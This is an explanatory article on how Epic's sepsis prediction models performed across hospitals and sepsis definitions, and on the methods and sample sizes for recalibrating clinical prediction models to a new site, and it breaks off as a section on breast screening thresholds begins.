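The Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently from Epic, so distribution shift may not explain all of the fall from Epic's figures to 0.63. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the university's account of the study, that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset at when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the government's health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts.

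A test elsewhere suggests this difference matters a great deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and colleagues measured version 1 against diagnosis codes in 2023 and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The patients also differed, so the definition can't account for the whole gap between 0.83 and 0.63. But a hospital that checked the model against its own codes might well have confirmed Epic's claim.

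The timing of the scores also matters because version 1 used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the score goes up, and the resulting alert is correct but useless. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, lists this form of leakage among the likely causes of version 1's poor results. According to Dutta and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues found that version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before treatment began. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly what the doctors already suspected.

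Refitting version 1 on local data would not have solved either problem. A hospital that re-estimated the weights using its own billing records would have had a model that predicted its own billing and still used antibiotics as an input.

Cull and colleagues also reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. Dutta and colleagues consider the study's potential for bias high. It identified sepsis patients by billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment doesn't improve. Dutta and colleagues know of no other study suggesting that the model has improved patients' outcomes.

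### Eleven sites and one average

Later tests of version 1 showed large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Its AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

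Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained those hospital figures from the researchers and reported them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Patel and colleagues collected 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and calculated an average AUROC for each tool with more than one study. The sepsis model's average was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's range.

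The 22 studies cover seven tools, however, and only three of the studies tested the sepsis model. Those three reported results from eleven sites, nine in the network just described and two at the University of Michigan, one of them from the 2021 study. The average is therefore weak evidence about hospitals in general, but the individual results are hardly reassuring, since none of the eleven reached 0.76.

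Epic's other tools had mixed results. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of COVID patients, to 0.85.

An Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies examined first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has local fitting built in. All three studies of the sepsis model did test version 1. But version 1 was still widely used in August 2025. By Epic's own count, reported by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations still used it that month, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

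### A version that hospitals can fit

Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. Its score combines the results of many small tree models, each trained to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. Epic trained the model to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which doctors use widely in research. A patient meets this definition when staff suspect an infection, as shown by orders for antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), and the patient's organ function worsens by a set amount.

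A hospital can run the model as Epic supplies it or first fit it to its own patients. If it fits the model, Epic sets the list of inputs and the general design, and the hospital matches each input to its own records and trains the model's decision trees on its past patients. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to fit the model.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems, each of which had fitted it to its own data. They used 227,091 encounters from just after each system switched over. The comparison below uses the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

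| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

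If a central office had given all four systems a threshold of 35, which suits MetroHealth, Emory would have caught slightly more than 60% of its cases and Oregon somewhat fewer. Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%, would probably have missed most of its cases, and its staff might have thought things were going well because they received so few alerts. With a threshold of 14 everywhere, Michigan would have caught 60% of its cases, and the other three would have caught more but with many more false alerts. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, which would have been too high for Michigan to reach 60% and lower than the other three needed.

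Each hospital group had trained its own trees, so a score of 25 came from a different model in each group. This local fitting makes a shared threshold harder to justify, and each hospital has to work out its own from local outcomes.

Thresholds with the same sensitivity can also create different workloads. Per 1,000 encounters, Michigan's threshold would produce about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones, while MetroHealth's would produce about 11 correct alerts and 40 false ones.

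The 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches, because it leaves out some patients who developed sepsis early. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and Epic advises ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the same thresholds would catch about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The remedy at Michigan may be to take blood sooner, a change in hospital procedure that refitting the software cannot replace.

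### A stay or a single prediction

Researchers ran version 2 at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, without fitting it to local data, and hid the scores from staff. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 31,951 hospital encounters, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.86 when counted by stay and 0.62 when counted by prediction.

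To count by stay, they gave each stay one score. For a patient with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay.

This method favors the model in several ways. The patients with sepsis had typically stayed for almost a week, but half of the others left within 4.7 hours, which is time for about 19 scores and gives little opportunity for a false alert. The method also doesn't count false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Finally, choosing the right score requires knowing when sepsis began, which a nurse looking at an alert cannot know.

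To count by prediction, Tuttle and colleagues went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

A patient might score above the threshold from the second hour of a stay and develop sepsis at the end of the fifth day. If we count by stay, the model has one success and no errors. If we count by prediction, it has about 110 false warnings, followed by about eight correct ones in the last eight hours. Both counts are correct, but the first is closer to what staff need if the hospital uses the score to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, and the second is closer if a nurse is expected to go to the bedside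 at every alert.

The alerts' reliability also depends on how it is measured. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of flagged patients at Tufts had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each correct one. When each prediction was counted separately, 4% of the warnings were correct, or about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the fitted versions. Staff would have to investigate four to eight alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any time later in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

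Hospitals often deal with this by muting further alerts for a patient after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have been useful. But Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, although the remaining alerts were no more accurate. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on, because that is how its nurses will use it.

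### One set of scores and three definitions

Tuttle and colleagues compare their results with those of Dutta and colleagues, who studied a version of the model fitted to Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the same region. The hospital system trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, then ran it for almost six months in 2024, over 198,494 encounters, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 when calculated per hospital stay and 0.84 when calculated per prediction.

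Dutta and colleagues then scored the same predictions against two other official definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 is the basis of hospital quality reporting to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the other, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across the population.

| Definition | Encounters that met it | AUROC by stay |
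|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The model, hospitals and patients are the same in every row, but the AUROC varies by nine points, almost as much as the ten-point difference among the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. Anyone who compares two hospitals' results without checking how each defined sepsis could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in patients or software. Checking the definition's name isn't enough, because studies can apply the same definition differently. For Sepsis-3, Wong and colleagues measured organ failure with a full clinical score, while Tuttle and colleagues used a quick version of it.

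The sepsis definition that gave the model its best AUROC did not give it the most reliable alerts. At thresholds chosen to balance false alarms against missed cases, 11.4% of flagged encounters were true cases under Sepsis-3 but only 6.8% were under SEP-1, largely because fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1. A hospital that wants better Medicare scores could reasonably judge the same software differently from one that wants to treat infections sooner.

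The choice of patients has an even larger effect. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those involved sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because it includes many easy comparisons, such as telling someone with a sprained ankle from someone with a dangerous infection.

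This probably also explains part of the spread among the four health systems. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs, and at each of them half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues note that more of the sepsis there began in the emergency department, where it tends to be easier to predict than sepsis that develops later in hospital. The 2021 study covered only hospital stays, so its AUROC of 0.63 isn't directly comparable with the 0.82 at Michigan five years later.

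### How much of the gain came from fitting?

Wong and colleagues provide the fairest comparison between the versions, because the four health systems kept version 1 running in the background after they switched. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every system. Being live may have given version 2 a small advantage. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct, which could not happen with version 1's hidden scores. But sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, and the hidden scores at Mass General Brigham did about as well as the live ones elsewhere, so the advantage was probably minor.

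Version 2 is therefore better, but the comparison can't show why. Epic replaced the regression with trees, revised the inputs, trained the model on a clinical definition instead of billing codes, and let hospitals fit it. Any of these changes could have improved the results. Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how the unfitted version would have performed, because all four systems had fitted theirs.

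The results from Tufts suggest that local fitting may not have been the main cause. Without it, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 measured by hospital stay, in the middle of the range for the four fitted versions and equal to the best figure that Wong and colleagues quote from Epic's own tests. Version 2 met its own range at a new network, whereas version 1 fell well short of its advertised range in Michigan. Better training labels and inputs could explain the difference, but with only one network it may also be luck.

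Counting by prediction seems to support fitting much more strongly, with 0.84 at Mass General Brigham against 0.62 at Tufts, but the two teams calculated these figures differently. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, while Dutta and colleagues appear to have pooled predictions from all hours. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, and at Tufts scores were also far more likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours than later. Pooling therefore improves a model's result if it gives higher scores to new arrivals, much as recognising the hospital improved the X-ray network's result. Tuttle and colleagues expect that fitting would improve their own results, and it probably accounts for some of the 0.22 difference, but there is no way to tell how much.

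Fitting did not give Mass General Brigham accurate probabilities either. Read as percentages, the scores were off by an average of about five percentage points for Sepsis-3, more than the 2.9% of patients who had it. This doesn't contradict Epic's claims, because Epic doesn't present the score as a probability, but a hospital would have to correct the scores before using the textbook rule to set a threshold.

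To measure what fitting adds, a hospital would have to run the fitted and unfitted versions on the same patients over the same weeks, using the same definition of sepsis and the same way of counting. None of these studies did this, but it looks feasible. Tufts has already run one version with its scores hidden, and Mass General Brigham has done the same with the other.

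## How is a system calibrated to a new site, and how much local data does it take?

Hospitals that adapt the second version of Epic's sepsis model retrain its decision trees on tens of thousands of their own patient encounters. Most ways of calibrating a system to a new site need far less data. The simplest needs only the local prevalence, and several others fit one or two numbers to a few hundred local cases with known outcomes. The methods that need less data can correct fewer kinds of shift, so a site has to know roughly what has changed before it picks one.

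Many of these methods work on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. It has no upper or lower limit, so adding to it never produces a probability above 100%.

### Re-anchoring to local prevalence

Re-anchoring is the earlier odds formula for a label shift, written with logarithms:

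logit(*p*_local) = logit(*p*_model) − logit(prevalence in training) + logit(local prevalence)

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.40. Prevalence was 25% in the training data and is 10% locally. The adjusted log-odds are −0.405 + 1.099 − 2.197 = −1.504, which is a probability of about 0.18.

The formula is correct if the model was well calibrated on its training population and only the prevalence has changed. It can fail without visible signs if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed too. Suppose the model predicts whether an infection will resist an antibiotic, and its only input is whether the patient took antibiotics recently. In training, 250 of 1,000 patients had taken them, and 40% of those had a resistant infection, compared with 20% of the other 750. At a hospital where prevalence is 10%, re-anchoring lowers the predicted risks to 18% and 8%.

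If only prevalence has changed, 220 of every 1,000 patients at the new hospital will have taken antibiotics. Of these, 40 will have a resistant infection, as will 60 of the other 780, so the re-anchored risks are right for both groups. But the local strain may spread regardless of who took antibiotics, making the true risk 10% in both groups. The re-anchored risks would then be wrong for every patient, but the total would still be right, with 100 resistant infections predicted per 1,000 patients and 100 occurring. The hospital would notice the error only if it compared predictions with outcomes in each group separately.

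Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, tested re-anchoring on data from real hospitals. Their models use health records to estimate which antibiotics will work before laboratory testing is complete. The data comprise 7.5 million results from four American medical centres. The researchers left out each centre in turn, trained the models on the other three, and compared predictions at the omitted centre before and after re-anchoring. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, giving more weight to fuller bins.

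Re-anchoring reduced the ECE in 15 of 20 combinations of centre and model, and left it unchanged or higher in the rest. The mean fell from 0.044 to 0.033. It fell more, from 0.061 to 0.037, in the five combinations where prevalence differed from the training data by at least three percentage points, and four of those five improved.

These results are probably slightly better than a hospital would get, because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the missing centre's actual prevalence over the same period. A hospital would have to use last year's figure or a guess. If it entered 15% when the true prevalence was 10%, the patient in the first example would get a risk of 0.26 instead of 0.18. They also resampled the data to create a site with 40% resistance, where re-anchoring cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. But the resampling kept the scores of resistant and susceptible infections as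 they were, so it guaranteed the label shift that the formula requires.

### Correcting the intercept and slope

With local outcomes, a site can estimate the correction directly:

logit(*p*_new) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*_model)

The analyst runs the model on local cases and fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. Medical statisticians call this logistic recalibration, and machine learning researchers call it Platt scaling. The intercept *a* shifts all the predictions, and the slope *b* pulls them together if it is below 1 or spreads them out if it is above 1. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* applies both corrections to models for stroke patients. It recommends changing only the intercept when the suspected problem is a different outcome rate, and using logistic recalibration when the original weights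 may be overfitted.

As long as *b* is positive, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help if some inputs matter more, and others less, than they did in training. For example, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, applied an older formula for predicting this lung inflammation, which can follow radiotherapy, to 580 patients at a Chinese centre. The formula badly underestimated their risk, and its predictions were too spread out. The slope correction multiplied every weight by 0.616, so the weight for lung dose fell from 0.138 to 0.085 and the weight for existing lung disease from 0.82 to 0.51. The AUROC was 0.628 before and after. A formula with lung dose as its only input reached 0.666, so the other inputs had apparently been making the ranking worse, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor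 could not correct that.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of reporting guidelines, notes that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects when they differ between settings.

Chen and colleagues then built a new model with nine inputs and tested it, unchanged, on 100 patients at another centre, 25 of whom developed pneumonitis. It ranked patients by risk as well as it had at the original centre, with an AUROC of 0.718 against 0.708, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.576 to 0.831. But it greatly overstated their risk. Its log-odds were too high by about 1.04, so a patient given a 50% risk should have been given about 26%. The calibration slope was 1.133, close to the ideal of 1, and Chen and colleagues suggest that correcting the intercept may be enough, though they didn't try it.

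Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the lower incidence at the second centre. But a fall from 31% to 25% lowers the log-odds by only 0.28, so re-anchoring would have removed about a quarter of the error. The rest may already have been present at the first centre. They report nearly perfect calibration there, yet their updated formula based on lung dose gives 47% for a patient with the average dose, when 31% of the patients developed pneumonitis. Some fitting software has an option that gives both outcomes equal total weight, which pushes the average prediction towards 50%. If they used it for the new model too, the predictions at the second centre would have been too high by about 1.10 in log-odds, close to what they found. Whatever the cause, an intercept estimated from the second centre's outcomes would have corrected the average prediction, which re-anchoring could not do.

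### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling is common for neural networks. It divides the network's raw outputs by a number *T* before they become probabilities. With two possible outcomes, this is:

logit(*p*_new) = logit(*p*_model) / *T*

Temperature scaling corrects the slope but not the intercept. A *T* above 1 makes predictions less extreme; a *T* of 1.41, for example, turns 90% into 83%. A prediction of 50% stays the same, and no prediction can cross 50%. The method suits a network whose predictions are too extreme in both directions, but it can't correct one that predicts a 60% risk for patients whose true risk is 30%.

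Changing the temperature can also make the average prediction too high or too low when the outcome is rare, because almost all the predictions are on the same side of 50%. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested several models on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The models included neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial data tables. One of these, TabICLv2, comes with a temperature of 0.9. When 3% of patients had the outcome and TabICLv2 had 3,000 patients to learn from, its average prediction was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points too low. Ebrahim attributes much of its poor calibration to the temperature, which a hospital might never think to check.

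The source of the cases used to fit the temperature also matters. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained nine kinds of image classifier to find pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They fitted each temperature on images held back from the training pool, then applied it to the dataset's official test images. The ECE hardly changed, from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 training runs. The test images differed noticeably from the training pool, and a simple classifier could distinguish normal X-rays from the two sets with an AUROC of 0.898. Vangala and colleagues don't conclude that temperature scaling is ineffective in general, but their result is a reason to ask where the calibration cases came from before relying on a developer's claim that a model is calibrated.

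When a system chooses among several grades of disease, vector scaling gives each grade its own multiplier and offset. *CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) compared vector scaling with temperature scaling on five versions of a system that grades diabetic eye disease. The uncorrected ECEs were between 0.17 and 0.27. Temperature scaling reduced them to between 0.055 and 0.149, and vector scaling to between 0.025 and 0.036. The test photographs came from the same sources as the training photographs, so these results don't show how well either method works at a new site.

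Isotonic regression does not assume that the error has a simple shape. The analyst sorts the local cases by score and looks at how often the outcome occurs as the score rises. Wherever the rate falls as the score rises, the method merges neighbouring cases and gives them their average rate. The corrected estimates therefore rise in steps and never fall as the score increases. The method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it cannot correct a wrong order. It also needs the most data of these corrections, because each step is estimated from only some of the cases. In Ebrahim's simulation, it did worse than correcting the intercept and slope, both with 100 local patients and with 500.

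### Choosing a new threshold

A site that only needs a decision can keep the system's scores and change the threshold. It runs the system on local cases with known outcomes, calculates the sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold that suits its costs and staffing. This helps when scores have shifted up or down but still rank cases well.

Sulman and colleagues measured how much it can recover. Their system grades retinal photographs from 0 to 4, which takes four cut-points. They scored its agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises an error by the square of its distance in grades. The full version of the system scored 0.746 on test images from EyePACS, a large screening collection, when the training data included EyePACS photographs, and 0.524 when it didn't.

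They then refitted the four cut-points on 200 labelled EyePACS photographs and tested the result on separate photographs, repeating this with 30 random samples of 200. The average score rose to 0.597, and another version of the system improved from 0.533 to 0.621. These gains were 0.07 to 0.09, and the full version recovered about a third of what it had lost. Refitting the cut-points of the version trained on EyePACS added only 0.011, so most of the improvement seems to come from differences in where the grades begin and end. But a plain network without the team's additions gained only 0.018, less than its typical variation between samples. Two hospitals with equally good local samples could therefore benefit quite differently, depending on the system they bought.

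A site without local labels can still set a threshold if it knows the prevalence. It ranks its cases by score and flags the highest-scoring ones, in proportion to the prevalence. Vangala and colleagues tried this on the children's X-rays. The threshold from the training pool gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787, and the prevalence rule gave 0.863. The best threshold they could find using the test labels gave 0.870, so the prevalence rule closed 92% of the gap between the training-pool threshold and the best one. The rule depends on a credible estimate of prevalence, and they don't recommend it for general use.

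The test conditions also favoured the rule, because 62.5% of the images showed pneumonia and most of the networks ranked the images very well. On the general ward described earlier, with 2% prevalence, the rule would flag only 20 patients in 1,000, whereas the alert had to flag 116 to catch 18 of the 20 who needed intensive care.

A new threshold cannot restore a system's performance at a site where the system no longer scores abnormal cases higher than normal ones. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, tested systems that look for abnormal growths in slides of breast tissue. On the original data, a threshold that caught at least 94% of the growths left about half of the benign slides unflagged. On 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, the systems flagged nearly all the benign slides at the same threshold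 (specificity 0.00 to 0.07). Setting a new threshold on 100 of the local slides and testing it on the rest did not restore the performance. Each test used only 18 slides, but the team averaged the results over 200 random draws. The new threshold failed because the AUROC for telling benign from atypical slides was between 0.45 and 0.60, not much better than guessing. Benign slides from Granada looked more like lesions to the systems, mainly because of how the hospital had produced the images.

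For one pair of diagnoses, the ranking was reversed, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.41, although only 19 slides were available. Platt scaling fitted to a reversed ranking gives a negative slope, which flips the ranking. Ebrahim treated negative slopes in the simulation as failures and kept the original scores. A hospital should probably do the same and look for the fault, since a system that is consistently wrong on a few cases may be wrong in a different way on later ones.

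### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't correct the probabilities. It gives each new case a set of possible answers that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The procedure is:

1. For each of *n* local cases with a known outcome, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.90 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 100 cases, this is the 91st.
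3. For a new case, keep every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than that value.

If the cutoff is 0.70, a patient with a 20% risk gets only "no", because the score for "no" is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, which is below the cutoff, and the score for "yes" is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, which is above it. A patient with a 40% risk gets both "yes" and "no", because both scores are below the cutoff, and the hospital can send such cases to a doctor.

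The 90% rate holds however bad the model's probabilities are, provided that the local cases and the new ones are random draws from the same source. With a poor model, many patients get both answers. The guarantee ends if the patient population later changes. It is also only an average over all patients. On the ward with 2% prevalence, a system that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time but miss every patient who needed intensive care.

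A hospital can avoid this by calculating separate values for positive and negative cases. For a 90% rate, the calculation then needs at least nine positive cases, because with fewer, the required position is past the end of the list. On that ward, finding nine positive cases would take about 450 patients, and the value would still vary a lot from one sample to the next.

### Refitting and fine-tuning

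In a regression with *k* inputs, refitting replaces α and every β:

logit(*p*) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Refitting the model's weights on local data can correct a concept shift, because it re-estimates how much each input should count at the new site. It can't make up for information that the site doesn't record, or for a badly defined outcome, such as sepsis identified from billing codes. The equivalent for a neural network is fine-tuning, in which the developer starts from the existing weights and continues training on local cases, sometimes changing only the last layer.

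A model refitted on few cases can pick up chance patterns. If two of the three local smokers happen to fall ill, for example, the model can give smoking too much weight. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) calculates how many cases a new regression needs to reach an average calibration slope of 0.9, which means its predictions are slightly too extreme. With five inputs, a 10% prevalence and an AUROC of 0.70, it needs 940 to 1,030 cases, about 100 of them with the outcome.

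Even that may not be enough for a particular hospital, because results for individual samples vary around the average. In Ebrahim's simulation, a standard regression method for small samples and two of the three pretrained networks learned from samples of 3,000 patients. Their predictions were close to the true risks in average, intercept and slope in only 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome rate was 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% when it was 3%.

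Refitting therefore often performs worse than simpler corrections. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting at regular intervals never performed better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to match it. Refitting did help in Innsbruck, but it used data from 4,888 patients.

*Improving prediction models with new markers* describes a compromise between recalibration and a full refit, which is to shrink the refitted weights part of the way back towards the recalibrated ones, so that a small sample can change them only a little. Another compromise is closed testing, which compares the corrections in turn and keeps the simplest one that fits about as well as a full refit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* recommends closed testing, and advises a full refit only when the sample is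 large.

Fine-tuning is harder to plan for because its effect can vary between networks. Vangala and colleagues adapted networks trained on general images to 4,420 X-rays, training either only the last layer or all the weights. Training all the weights instead of only the last layer raised one network's AUROC by 0.103. It left another network's AUROC unchanged and lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.835 to 0.775.

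### How many local cases are enough?

Results from recent experiments seem to conflict on how much local data is enough. *MedJev* (2026) evaluates a system that predicts medical outcomes without training on the particular task. For deaths in hospital, Platt scaling on 50 labelled cases cut the system's expected calibration error from 0.286 to about 0.03. But Ebrahim found that recalibrating on 100 cases could make predictions less accurate. In one scenario with a 10% outcome rate and a model built on 500 patients, Platt scaling on 100 local patients raised the average distance between predicted and true risks from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

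The difference comes mostly from how wrong the original predictions were. With 100 patients and a 10% outcome rate, the local rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A correction that uncertain greatly improves a model that is off by 29 points but is likely to harm one that is off by 1.5. With 500 patients, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and in the same simulation the correction left the predictions about as good as before or slightly better.

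Ebrahim also tried the correction on real patients in two cases where the outcome rate differed between populations. In an international stroke trial, 80% of patients in one population died or became dependent, against 55% in the other. Platt scaling on 500 patients reduced the average error from 20–22 points to 1.4–2.3. For sepsis, where the rates were 4.9% and 19%, it reduced the error from 12–14 points to 2.5–3.3. Using 100 patients helped less.

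But when a model had already been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibrating it on 500 more usually made it slightly worse. Ebrahim therefore recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients if the population differs or the development sample was small, and not recalibrating if the development sample was large and came from the same population. This evidence comes from one researcher's simulation with a few real datasets, so 500 is only a sensible starting point.

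When an outcome is rare, the total number of patients can be misleading, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many patients have the outcome. The table shows how many local cases it takes to estimate the outcome rate to within a fifth of its true value, 19 times out of 20.

| Local outcome rate | Cases needed | Of these, with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 220 | 67 |
| 10% | 860 | 86 |
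| 3% | 3,100 | 93 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |

A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a year would have enough cases for the first row after about three months, and for the last row after nine and a half years. By then its patients and procedures would have changed, and the oldest cases would no longer represent the clinic. These figures are only for adjusting the overall level. Fitting a slope takes more cases, and fitting a staircase or a full set of weights takes more still. Showing that the adjusted system is safe also takes more cases than adjusting the level.

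A small clinic with a rare outcome may do best to re-anchor the system to a prevalence figure from a regional registry, accepting the risk that the clinic differs from the original setting in more than prevalence. It could also pool its cases with those of other clinics, if they really are similar.

### Testing the adjusted system on fresh cases

Any correction looks good on the cases used to fit it. An intercept correction makes the average prediction equal the outcome rate in those cases, even if that rate is unusual for the site. Suppose the true rate is 10%, but 15 of the 100 patients in the sample happen to have the outcome. The corrected model will predict an average risk of 15%, which matches the sample but overstates the average risk of later patients by half. Chen and colleagues note that their own recalibrated formulas have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 because of the method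 used, so these values don't show that the formulas are good.

The same problem arises when an analyst fits several corrections properly and then uses the test cases to choose between them. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fitted their correction curves on separate data, but for each model they kept the version with the lowest ECE on the test set and reported that ECE. For a group of models trained at Stanford, the median ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.014 after isotonic regression. The team calls these estimates optimistic, and the true median is probably somewhat higher than 0.014, but choosing the best of a few versions can hardly explain so large a fall.

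A site can avoid this by holding back some of its labelled cases for testing, as Sulman and colleagues did. If cases are scarce, it can fit the correction on four-fifths of them, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every case has been tested on. Cases from the following months are better still, because they also show whether the correction lasts. The site should also test the uncorrected system on the same cases to see whether the correction helped, since in Ebrahim's simulation it often didn't.

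Passing a statistical test on a few hundred cases is weak evidence that recalibration worked. Ebrahim recalibrated models whenever one test found a problem, then used a second test to check for remaining error. Of the recalibrated models that passed the second test, only about half gave predictions close enough to the true risks.

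## What did breast screening programmes have to adjust?

Researchers in Britain and Switzerland have tested systems from three companies on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). In most tests, the system ranked the images well but flagged far too many women, and changing the decision threshold corrected much of that. The right threshold depended on the scanner, its software and the people reading the images alongside the system, so a threshold that suited a clinic one year could be wrong a few years later.

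### Where a system enters double reading

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two trained readers look at each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. This double reading is compulsory (abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). If the readers disagree, one or more further readers decide, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman.

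A system can replace the second reader or act as an extra one. If it replaces the second reader, arbitrators review any case where it disagrees with the first reader, so a threshold that is too low mostly wastes staff time. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, assume that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. On that assumption, a system that saves 100 reads but causes 20 extra arbitrations saves no time.

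### London thresholds that were local but old

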